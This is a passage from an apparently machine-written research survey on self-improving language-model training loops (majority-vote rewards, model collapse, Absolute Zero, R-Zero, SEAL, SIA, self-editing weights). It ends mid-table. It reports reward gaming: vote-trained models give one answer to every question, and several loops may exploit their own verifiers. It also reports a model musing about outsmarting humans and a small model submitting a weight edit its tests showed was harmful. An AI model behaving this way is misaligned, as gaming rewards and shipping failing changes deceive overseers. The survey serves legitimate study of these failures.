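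The cost depends on how often the original model produces its own top-rated answer, $y^*(x)$. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 100 if the top-rated answer turns up once in 100 attempts on every prompt, and a million if it turns up once in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method that only samples and rates the original model's answers, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows almost in proportion to this coefficient.

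The proof leaves some room for agency even inside a fixed recipe, because a system can gain by choosing how it samples answers. The limit assumes the same number of samples for every prompt, and an algorithm that decides how many to take for each prompt can beat it. An algorithm that deliberately explores unfamiliar answers can need far fewer samples when the problem has a helpful structure.

The top-rated answer can still be wrong, and sharpening then makes the mistake more frequent, as in the second row of the worked example.

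### When the check is perfect

A perfect check, such as a correct answer key, never accepts a wrong answer. Improvement still levels off, because the model learns only from problems it gets right only some of the time.

Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. If it has an even chance of success on each attempt, it will almost certainly produce both right and wrong answers to compare. If its chance is 1%, there is only a 15% probability that at least one attempt will succeed. If its chance is 99%, there is the same 15% probability that at least one will fail. A fixed list therefore contains fewer useful problems as training goes on.

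Zelikman and colleagues encountered this problem with STaR. On GSM8K, the final training data covered only 28.7% of the available problems, and hints contributed just half a percentage point of that. Hints helped more on CommonsenseQA, where they added 8.5% of the problems. But a model given the answer may write an explanation it could not have found without it, and some problems were too hard even with the answer given.

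New problems can restart a loop. In the addition experiments, the researchers introduced longer sums after 20 rounds, and the model then solved many sums with nine and ten digits, longer than any it had trained on. People supplied these harder problems, but a model can also write its own.

### New abilities or better reliability

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with checkable answers gives a model new abilities or only makes it more reliable at what it could already do. This matters for self-improvement because a loop that only improves reliability probably can't take a model past its original limits.

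An ordinary test score can't show whether training gave a model new abilities or made it more reliable at what it could already do. Olmo 3's small assistant solved more MATH problems after reinforcement learning, but it might have been able to solve the extra ones before, only less often. A better test gives both versions many attempts at each problem. If the original eventually solves everything the trained version solves, the training has mostly improved reliability.

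The sharpening account supports the reliability view, at least for training without outside feedback. So does the experiment by Song and colleagues, in which first attempts improved while the range of problems the model could ever solve shrank. But the range shrank with imperfect checks and not with true answers, so the experiment is weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a good answer key.

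By contrast, Kadlčík and Štefánik found that continuous training with an answer key steadily reduced the share of problems their model could not solve. However, they gave the model a limited number of attempts at each problem, and a model that fails 16 times might still solve the problem on the thousandth try.

STaR's addition results suggest that the two views are closer than they sound. Without hints, the model generally stayed poor at sums of one length until it was good at sums one digit shorter, and reliability at one length made the next learnable. The same reasoning applies to problems with many steps. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it succeeds about 60% of the time. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach,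 and train on the solution, without having learned any new kind of step. A loop could go well beyond the original model in this way, provided that someone keeps supplying problems of the right difficulty.

### CARE: a fixed recipe in a real business

Customers bring a customer-service system a steady supply of new problems. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop that the delivery company Keeta uses in seven regions, including Brazil, Hong Kong and Saudi Arabia. Keeta wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with a cheaper in-house model of 31 billion weights. The first version learned from records of past conversations. After that, each version served some of the customers, and its failures became the training data for the next.

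There is no answer key for a whole conversation about a missing meal, so most of the work goes into producing reliable feedback. A separate frontier model looks for failures in the conversations and works out whether the in-house model or something else, such as a faulty tool, caused them. If the in-house model was at fault, the frontier model finds the first wrong decision and writes a correction. The in-house model then acts as both student and teacher. The student responds to the situation as it normally would, while the teacher also sees the diagnosis and the correction. Training moves the student's response towards the teacher's.

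Each new version faces 559 simulated cases. An inspection of the resulting conversations also gives the share with a confirmed mistake. The last column compares customer satisfaction with that of GPT-5.4 over the same period:

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Conversations with a mistake | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| After round 1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 |
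| After round 2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 |
| After round 3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 |
| After round 4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 |
| After round 5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | |

The gains continued for longer than in most of the earlier loops, and replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving an order by about 70%. Progress was uneven, though. In the last round, the model made half as many mistakes but passed slightly fewer cases. The drop in mistakes may also be partly due to the model learning what the inspection checks for, because the same procedure is used to find failures for training and to grade new versions, although on separate conversations. Customer ratings, a more independent check, support the claim that the model matches GPT-5.4 but not that it is better, because its leads in the last two periods were not statistically significant.

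Another experiment showed how much depends on the training method. Jiang and colleagues trained the fourth-round model on the same few hundred corrections, but with two standard methods instead. Training it to imitate the corrections made it call tools without stopping. Ordinary preference training taught it to hand customers to a human immediately. That version passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases, but its mistake rate was 1.9%, slightly lower than that of the version the company deployed, because it did too little to make many mistakes. A loop that kept the version with the lowest mistake rate would have chosen it, but CARE averages the two scores, which exposed the failure.

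Jiang and colleagues describe CARE as self-improving in its weights and training experience but "not autonomous". They keep diagnosis outside the model because a model that diagnosed its own failures would reinforce its errors. People write the company's policies, repair faulty tools and approve every release. CARE may not count as self-improvement under Yang and colleagues' definition, which requires the loop to run without continuing human correction. The in-house model also does not choose what it practises, because customers bring the problems and the frontier model selects which failures become lessons.

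## Self-directed learning without reliable feedback

Jiang and colleagues kept diagnosis outside the model they were training. Other researchers have removed the outside check to study the effect. Their systems could still act and revise, and several improved for a while, but they had no dependable way to detect when the improvement stopped.

### Asking a model to check its own work

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. The models struggled, and sometimes their scores fell.

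A model can lower its score by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right. On review it corrects a quarter of its wrong answers (5 of 20) but changes less than a tenth of its right ones (6 of 80) to wrong ones, so it ends up with 79. The review has to be more careful when the first answers are better, because there are more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

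That result describes the models of 2023. Newer reasoning models often recheck their steps and catch mistakes before they answer. However, they learned much of this through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, so they did get outside feedback during training. Small models can still be poor at checking their own work, as the study of self-evolving models mentioned earlier found.

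### Training on a majority vote

A model without an answer key can answer the same question many times and see which answer comes up most. Wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the most common answer is usually more reliable than a single attempt. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used the most common answer to set rewards in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At each training step, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The software treated the most common answer to each problem as correct, gave a reward of 1 to every answer that matched it and 0 to the rest, and updated the weights. The vote replaces the verifier, and the method should work as long as the generation-verification gap is positive.

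Suppose that on one question the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. In a vote over 32 attempts, the wrong answer wins about 84% of the time, the right answer wins 9%, and the rest are ties. Nearly every update therefore rewards the mistake. If each update doubles the odds of the answer that is ahead, and we ignore the few votes that the less likely answer wins, the numbers change as follows. The second row shows a question on which the model starts out right 60% of the time.

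| Updates | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, starting at 40% | 40% | 25% | 14% | 8% | 4% |
| Accuracy, starting at 60% | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 96% |
| Share of answers rewarded, in both cases | 60% | 75% | 86% | 92% | 96% |

The rewards are identical, so they don't show which of the two questions the model was getting wrong. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in general, the reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

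This can still raise the average score. If 70 of 100 questions are like the second row and 30 are like the first, the model's accuracy rises from 54% to about 70%, even though it has almost lost the ability to answer those 30.

Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on three collections of competition problems and tested it on three others. With two of the training collections, voting did about as well as training with the true answers, and with all three, its best score was roughly double the original model's. But with DAPO, a training collection of 17,398 problems, the score peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training with the true answers kept improving the model beyond that point.

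### From agreement to one answer for everything

The collapse was more extreme than the worked example suggests. The model began to write almost random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earns the maximum reward under the voting rule, because identical answers always agree. The reward jumped at about the time accuracy collapsed, so a system that tracked only its own reward would have rated this period as its best.

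*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that was trained by majority vote on science questions. Asked how much sugar to add to 100 grams of water for a solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. Asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both answers earned the full reward. The model could apparently still do the science, but training had taught it to ignore its own work when giving a final answer.

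In *From the Inside Out* (2026), a somewhat larger model showed an earlier stage of the same problem. Training by voting made its answers agree with each other much faster than training with true answers did, but without a matching gain in accuracy.

As a remedy, Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when the score on them peaks. This works, but it reintroduces outside feedback for the most important decision in the run, which is when to stop. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a method that uses rephrased versions of each question as well as the original. In tests with three Qwen models, the accuracy of an ordinary vote dropped sharply during training, while this version's accuracy stayed stable. Another method, TTRL-Guard, is designed to detect when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervene before a wrong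 majority becomes established.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the survey that describes TTRL-Guard, concludes that such safeguards reduce the bias but that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Rephrasing a question, for instance, can reveal that an answer depends on the wording, but it would not expose a model that answers 0 to everything, because the answers would still match. In R-Zero, a system that writes its own problems, the voted labels became less accurate as the problems got harder. Training by vote therefore looks safest when the model already gives the correct answer more often than any single wrong one, the run is short, and someone has a few known correct answers to help decide when to stop.

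### Model collapse and the effect of real data

Training a model on the majority vote among its own answers strengthens whatever it already prefers. Plain imitation, where the model trains on all its answers without selecting among them, leaves it unchanged if the supply of answers is unlimited.

Real training sets are limited, though, which can lead to model collapse, the loss of variety and quality that can occur when each new model trains on text from the previous one. Suppose a rare word makes up one in every 1,000 examples, and each new model trains on 1,000 examples written by its predecessor. The word has a 37% chance of being missing from the first set. If it is, the new model never learns to use it, and no later model can get it back. After ten rounds, the chance that the word is gone is about 84%. This loss happens by chance alone, even though the word's expected frequency stays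 at one in 1,000.

Some researchers have worried that the spread of AI-written text will do this to language models in general. The usual reply is that developers also have real text. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out how much difference it makes. Let $P^*$ be the probabilities of the next token in real text, $P_t$ the model's probabilities after $t$ rounds, and $a$ the share of fresh real data in each round, with the model's own output making up the rest. If there is unlimited data and training fits it perfectly, the new model's probabilities are a weighted average of the two:

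$$P_{t+1} = aP^* + (1-a)P_t$$

Subtracting $P^*$ from both sides shows what happens to the error:

$$P_{t+1} - P^* = (1-a)(P_t - P^*)$$

Each round multiplies the error by $1-a$, where $a$ is the fraction of real data. With 10% real data, about 12% of the original error remains after 20 rounds, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. With 1% real data, about 82% remains, and with none, the error does not shrink.

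Hardt proves that the share of real data can even shrink over time, as long as the sum of the shares grows without limit. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, and less than 5% of the error remains after 20 rounds. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum levels off, and the error never falls below half its original size.

The formula assumes that each round's data replaces the old data. Developers often keep all of it, so the error shrinks more slowly because new real text makes up a shrinking share of the dataset. If the initial dataset is the same size as each addition, and a tenth of each addition is real text, about 77% of the error remains after 20 rounds, compared with 12% when the data is replaced.

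With limited samples, each round adds some random error, so the total may level off above zero instead of disappearing. Hardt's analysis of limited samples covers squared loss, which is common in predicting quantities, not the loss that language models use, so it gives no figure for where a language model's error would settle. Rare items can also still vanish, but with 100 fresh real examples in every 1,000, the lost word has roughly a 10% chance of returning each round, so its disappearance is no longer permanent. Keeping old data is a disadvantage in the formula, but it helps here because an original example stays in the training data.

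This is a good reply to the fear that training on generated text must ruin a model. It is a weaker case for self-improvement, because the formula moves the model towards the real text but not beyond it. One way to go beyond that text is to look for outside information. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) proposes that self-training systems seek new context and sources of tasks so that they don't run out of things to learn.

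### Seven games without a score

An agent that acts in an environment gets some outside information even if nobody grades it, because it sees what its actions do. *S3Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn from this information in seven text games, including Minesweeper, Tetris, Snake, the strategy game Plants-vs-Zombies, and Trust Evolution, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat.

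The agent practises on lenient versions of the games. In Minesweeper it gets two extra lives, and in Snake a collision does no harm. With each move, it estimates how many points the move will earn. It sees how the board changes but not its true score. The test uses new boards and usually stricter or harder conditions. In Snake, for example, the first collision ends the game.

Seven commercial models each played 30 practice games of every kind, with a three-game test at the start and after every third practice game. Their weights stayed the same. What carried over from one game to the next was either the full record of earlier games, with the model's own scores for its moves, or a summary of the lessons that the model wrote itself. The table gives the average test scores of the two newest models, which are comparable only within a row:

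| Game | GPT-5.5, full record | GPT-5.5, summary | Gemini 3.5 Flash, full record | Gemini 3.5 Flash, summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzle | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| Minesweeper | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Nullify (arithmetic) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Tetris | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Snake | 9.1 | 10.7 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 44.0 | 33.5 | 44.7 | 43.9 |
| Trust Evolution | 7.8 | 8.7 | 17.2 | 14.4 |

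Neither kind of memory is always better, and on the chess puzzle one model did better with summaries and the other with full records. Shi and colleagues argue that summaries help when a short rule covers the game, and that full records help when success depends on the exact state of the board. In Tetris, for example, o3-mini did better with a summary that included advice to look at the next block, try different rotations and keep the surface low. In Snake, GPT-4o's summary was to move towards food and avoid walls. This advice is correct but doesn't specify which way to turn on a particular board, and GPT-4o's score fell from 1 to 0.

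The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. By the researchers' measure, five of the seven models improved more with summaries than with full records in Tetris, and only four of the seven improved more with full records in Snake. The measure also counts only the periods when a model is above its starting score. With three games per test, a model that learned nothing would sometimes exceed that score by luck, and this would count as improvement.

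Shi and colleagues also tried changing the weights. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on its own practice games for 19 rounds. In the training data, they kept the moves the model had rated highly and dropped or corrected the others. At test time, the model had no record or summary to consult.

| Game | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Evolution | 0 | Peak of 30, average of 8.7 |
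| Chess puzzle | 0 | Mostly 0, then 0.07 at the end |
| Snake | 0 | Reached 1 three times, then fell back to 0 |
| Minesweeper, Nullify and Tetris | 0 | 0 throughout |
| Plants-vs-Zombies | 23 | 6 after every round |

Trust Evolution shows that weight training can work without a true score. It can also do harm, as in Plants-vs-Zombies, where the model lost most of its skill in the first round and never recovered it. Shi and colleagues think the model may have learned habits that suited only the lenient version, or may have relied on inaccurate scores it gave itself. The three games stuck at zero may have produced too few successes to learn from. These results don't show that memory beats weight training in general, because the memory tests used stronger models.

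### Recognising a good move and learning from it

The games also show how well recent models judge their own work. Shi and colleagues compared the seven commercial models' estimates with the actual points for 116,117 moves. In five of the games, the models were right 82% to 88% of the time about whether a move had earned anything, though most moves earned nothing, so a model could often be right by expecting nothing. In Trust Evolution, where the result depends on an opponent's hidden strategy, they were right 67% of the time. On the chess puzzle, which involves tracking many pieces at once, they were right 50% of the time, and for 37% of moves they expected points but earned none.

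The model did not learn more when it judged its moves more accurately. The researchers divided each run into blocks of practice and compared how accurately the model judged its moves in each block with how much its score rose at the next test. The correlation was −0.01. They conclude that the agent must both recognise a successful action and turn it into a rule it can use in a new situation.

The individual cases fit this conclusion. In Plants-vs-Zombies, GPT-5.5 wrote itself sensible advice about producing resources early and covering threatened lanes, but its test score then fell from 38.7 to 32.3. The advice did not cover what to do about a particular zombie with a particular budget. The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence, because random variation in such short tests would hide a modest link between judgement and learning, though probably not a strong one.

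### A vague goal and a hidden exam

The agents in S3Gym had a specific game to improve at. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much less information and much more freedom. The agent receives a goal in ordinary language, such as "become a better physicist", and has to decide what that means, what it lacks, which data to use and how to train. It can change a model's weights or the scaffold around it, and it has to write its own tests and decide when to run them. The resulting system then takes an exam that the agent has not seen, with 520 expert-written questions covering six goals.

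This arrangement resembles Schaul's, in which an outside observer judges the learner but the judgement never reaches it. Of the six decisions on the ladder of human control, the agent makes those about the data, the method and the tests it uses along the way. People still set the broad goal and write the exam that determines whether the agent succeeded.

The agents routinely completed rounds of training and scaffold changes. Few of these rounds improved the model's weights, and the gains were unstable. The best result from changing the scaffold still scored below Qwen-Agent, a human-built scaffold.

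Both missing ingredients seem to have contributed. The agents often chose training data that did not match the goal. They also trusted their own narrow tests, and gains on those tests often failed to carry over to the hidden exam. These problems reinforce each other. An agent that takes "better physicist" to mean better at textbook mechanics could collect mechanics problems, test itself on more of them and see its score rise without discovering that it had misunderstood the goal. Further searching and training also sometimes erased earlier improvements. An agent with a dependable test could have kept the earlier checkpoint.

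## Models that choose their own problems, data and updates

The agents in *Aspire* could choose nearly everything about their training but had no reliable way to test the result. Other systems let the model choose only one or two things, such as the problems it practises on, and check the outcome more reliably by using something other than the model to judge it.

### Absolute Zero: problems that a computer can check

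To avoid running out of useful problems, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. Hiding one of the three pieces makes a problem:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it.
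- **Induction:** given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Other inputs and outputs stay hidden to test it.

The same model then attempts the problems, the computer checks its answers, and reinforcement learning trains it both to write problems and to solve them. Its only starting example was a program that returns its input.

The model chose what the programs did, from manipulating text to calculating the area of a triangle. People chose the programming language, the three kinds of problem and the reward formulas. They also wrote the rules for rejecting programs that crash, import risky software packages or give different outputs when run twice. Running a program gives the correct answer even if the program is strange or pointless, so this feedback is about as reliable as any in machine learning, but it doesn't measure whether a problem is worth practising.

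### A reward for the right difficulty

Zhao and colleagues use difficulty as a substitute for usefulness. Let $\bar{r}$ be the share of the model's attempts at a problem that succeed. The reward for proposing the problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the model solves a problem in 2 of 8 attempts, $\bar{r}$ is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75. The reward is 0.125 for a problem it solves in 7 of 8 attempts, and zero for one it always or never solves.

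The formula seems to favour problems that are barely possible, since a single success in 8 attempts earns 0.875. But a problem that hard will often produce no successes at all. If each of $n$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the average reward works out as

$$(1-p) - (1-p)^n$$

With 8 attempts, the average reward is highest, at 0.65, when $p$ is about 0.26. At $p = 0.01$ it is only 0.07. The model therefore earns the most reward on average by proposing problems it solves about a quarter of the time, like the one in the example.

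Absolute Zero training raised the average of the coding and mathematics scores from 39.8 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and from 40.2 to 50.4 for a version of it specialised in code. Zhao and colleagues point out that the second result is 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected. However, that model started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B and reached 48.6 after training on 57,000 mathematics problems, so human selection did slightly better than Absolute Zero from the same starting point. Among models that started from the coding version, Absolute Zero's 50.4 was well above the next best score of 44.3.

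Zhao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered, though they had the resources to do this with only one model. When the model still proposed problems but was no longer trained to propose better ones, it scored 45.4 instead of 46.8. The score fell further when they stopped showing it earlier problems to differ from (43.8) or kept only the deduction problems (43.3). The variety that people built into the system seems to have mattered more than training the model to choose problems.

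A Llama model trained in this way unexpectedly wrote, while reasoning about a problem, that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". It is unclear what one sentence from a small model shows, but the reward depends only on the answer and its format, so the training would not discourage such reasoning. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these systems still need human oversight.

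### Agreement in place of an answer key

Running code can't settle most questions written in ordinary language. Two systems from August 2025 still have a model write its own problems, but use a majority vote to decide the answers.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers that match it, the Challenger's reward is

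$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. Each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 problems and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven answers agree.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) have one model both propose and solve problems, given only a prompt that describes a topic, such as algebra word problems. The model answers each problem four times. In arithmetic and algebra, a vote among these answers decides which one is treated as correct. For programming, the model writes five tests along with each problem, and the reward for a solution is the share of tests it passes. The model earns the full reward for proposing any problem that is neither too easy nor too hard.

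The three rules value difficulty differently. The table applies them to eight attempts, leaving out R-Zero's penalty for similar problems:

| Attempts that succeed (Absolute Zero) or agree (the others) | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Self-Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

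R-Zero rewards the Challenger for finding problems that divide the Solver, but a vote becomes less reliable when the answers are divided, so the labels should get worse if the Challenger succeeds. Absolute Zero doesn't have this conflict because it uses Python, whose answer is right however hard the problem is.

They did. Huang, Yu and colleagues checked samples of the labels with two outside models, GPT-4o and Gemini. They also tried a version in which one model played both roles. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, which had an average mathematics score of 42.6 before training:

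| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | |
| Correct labels, according to Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| Mathematics score | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |
| Correct labels with one shared model | 63% | 47% | 33% | 34% |
| Mathematics score with one shared model | 47.3 | 47.0 | 45.6 | 43.9 |

The two checkers' results differ by up to 14 points, so neither is a true answer key, but both show a steady decline. The problems also seem to have become harder, since the first-round Solver matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first round's problems but only 47% of the third round's.

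Poor labels can't be the only reason for the drop in round 4. The score was highest in round 3, when about half the labels were wrong by Gemini's count. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion weights, began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were right. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a loss of variety, as in model collapse, also contributed. Larger models took longer to decline, but all of them eventually did.

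Still, three rounds produced a useful gain. The final score in the main results is 49.9, slightly above the figure in the table. Training the same model on mathematics problems with human-checked answers gives an average of 50.6 on the same seven tests, so the model's own problems were nearly as good. Running R-Zero before training on the human-labelled problems raised the score by 2.35 points compared with training on those problems alone.

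Chen and colleagues did not measure how label quality changed from round to round, but one of their examples shows how voting could produce a wrong label. After 20 steps of training, the model generated the problem 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. It rounded 3.69 down to 3 and answered 235, but the correct answer is about 235.7. If most of its attempts made the same error, the vote would reward the wrong answer.

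Chen and colleagues' model with 3 billion weights improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on multiplication and from 44.0% to 60.0% on algebra, and a coding model of the same size improved from 32.0% to 39.1% on programming. When they rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the right format, it reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on algebra, so formatting could account for most of the algebra gain. They report the best test score from any point in 100 steps of training, which is somewhat higher than a user without the test answers could expect.

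Newer systems extend the idea. *LongZero* (2026) applies it to reasoning over long texts, and *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the problem-writer and the solver, so that the loop can include tasks without checkable answers. In *Self-Evolve With a Reference* (2026), which studies agents that use tools, the pass rate of one unchanged agent fell from 71.8% to 39.4% over four stages of generated tasks, while its tool calls per task roughly doubled. This suggests that the tasks got harder, but the researchers caution that it doesn't prove they were inherently harder. Badly written tasks would also lower the pass rate.

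### SEAL: a model that writes its own study notes

A model can also choose how to learn from material that someone gives it. Fine-tuning on a passage of text is a surprisingly poor way to teach a model the facts in it. In SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, the model rewrites the passage into better training data. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call this rewritten data a self-edit. The method has two loops, and the inner one tests a single self-edit:

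1. The model reads a passage and writes a list of things that follow from it.
2. Training software fine-tunes the model on the list.
3. The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop trains the model to write better lists. For each of 50 passages, the model writes five lists, and the inner loop tests each one three times. The software keeps the list that led to the best answers and fine-tunes the model to write more lists like it. This rewards lists that are useful in training, whether or not they look good to a reader.

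Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 974 questions about new passages:

| Training data | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

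With one passage at a time, the lead over GPT-4.1's notes is about seven questions, too few to show that the smaller model writes better notes. The lead is more convincing with 200 passages. Either way, the outer loop brought a fairly small model up to the level of a much stronger one at writing notes. The smaller model learned, among other things, to write more detailed notes. Asking for longer notes also helped, and the outer loop added a similar gain on top of that.

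The feedback is good but takes a lot of computation. Checking an answer against a key takes almost no time, but testing one self-edit requires training a model and then examining it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round needs 750 trial updates (50 passages, five lists per passage, three tests per list) to select 50 examples of good notes. This takes about six hours on two high-end processors. Most of the benefit came in the first two rounds.

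The gains also don't accumulate well. When the model was updated on eight passages one after another, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones. The reward measured only how well an update taught the new passage, so it didn't discourage updates that made the model forget what it already knew. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising such updates.

SEAL also needs someone to supply questions and answers for every training passage. The SEAL paper proposes having the model write its own questions while the passage is still in its context, which could let SEAL learn from any text. But the model would then influence its own feedback, and it might come to write questions that its notes happen to answer.

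In a second experiment, a model with 1 billion weights chose settings, such as the learning rate and whether to add rotated copies of the examples, for training on visual puzzles. After the model was trained to make these choices, 29 of 40 led to a correct solution, up from 8. With settings designed by people, the model solved every puzzle, but the researchers had picked puzzles that could be solved with such settings.

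*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that these choices are narrow. In principle, a self-edit could be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. SEAL's model can write data and pick some settings, but people set in advance the template it fills in and how the training software applies the result.

### SIA: changing the scaffold and the weights

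An agent called SIA (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) has a wider choice. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tries to improve a different model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at a particular task. Claude reads a complete log of the model's attempts and their scores, then either rewrites the scaffold or starts a round of reinforcement learning using an algorithm it picks. People supply the task, the verifier and a limit on the number of steps. Claude doesn't change, so SIA is closer to an agent that trains other models than to a model that improves itself.

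On all three tasks, Claude began with the scaffold and turned to the weights when progress stalled. Higher scores are better in each row:

| Task | First scaffold | Best after scaffold changes | Best after weight changes too | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speed of a processor program used in predicting protein structure | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
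| Cleaning up noisy gene measurements | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Scaffold changes alone produced about two thirds of the total gain on the legal task and four fifths on the gene task, but almost none on the processor program. Weight changes then cut that program's running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds. Hebbar and colleagues never combined weight changes with the first scaffold, so the effect of weight changes alone is unknown. The second stage also gave the model many more attempts, which may explain some of the improvement.

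The legal result has a more serious problem. During the weight updates, the model wrote programs to classify the cases and was rewarded for how well each program did on the test cases. The 70.1% score comes from those same cases, so the model may do worse on new ones. The conference version, *SIA-W*, reports a gain of 16 points over scaffold changes alone on this task, compared with 20.1 in the original.

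Hebbar and colleagues argue that weight changes give a model an intuition for the subject that no scaffold can provide. This is plausible for the processor program, where the trained model used techniques that had not appeared before. It is less convincing for the gene task, where the important discovery was two lines of code that round the results to whole numbers and remove negative ones. Scaffold changes could easily have produced those lines, though they never did.

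The researchers also warn that because the scaffold and the weights both adapt to the same verifier, they may come to exploit its weaknesses together, and that the result may be fragile if either one changes. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) switches from changing the scaffold to training the weights based on which kinds of failure remain, rather than waiting for the score to stall.

### Editing the weights by hand

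All of these systems rely on ordinary training software to change the weights. Fan, He and colleagues removed that step in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to a copy of its weights, its graded answers to mathematics problems and a limited number of test runs. The model could examine its internal activity and write new values into most of the weights, but the software blocked ordinary training. It therefore had to work out what was going wrong and which weights to change.

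In the main series of eight sessions, the software tested each proposed edit once on practice problems that the model could not otherwise use, and the model then decided whether to submit the edit. The model withdrew in five sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. Two of those three edits clearly improved accuracy on 490 new problems, and the better one raised it from 57.2% to 63.8%.

The edit repaired a fairly specific failure, in which the original model sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of space. On one problem it wrote the same sentence 549 times. After the edit, fewer answers ran out of space, so much of the gain probably came from finishing more solutions, with little change in mathematical ability. The gain is still useful, and the edited model needs no extra computation to answer.

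Size made a large difference. The version with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion broke their copies. The 9-billion-weight model submitted its edit even though its accuracy had fallen from 47.5% to zero. It had the same tools and tests as the largest model, and its test results should have stopped it, so access to feedback was not enough to prevent a harmful edit.

Fan and colleagues present the work as a step towards recursive self-improvement. However, every session began with the original weights, and a successful edit replaced the previous one rather than building on it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the edited model would be better at finding the next edit.

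### How much the choosing added

Comparing these systems by their total gains would be misleading, because they used different models and tests. Four of the experiments allow a better comparison. In each, the researchers also ran a version in which the model still wrote the problems or notes but had no training in how to choose them:

| System and test | Points gained, untrained choices | Points gained, trained choices |
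|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero, 7B, coding and mathematics | 5.6 | 7.0 |
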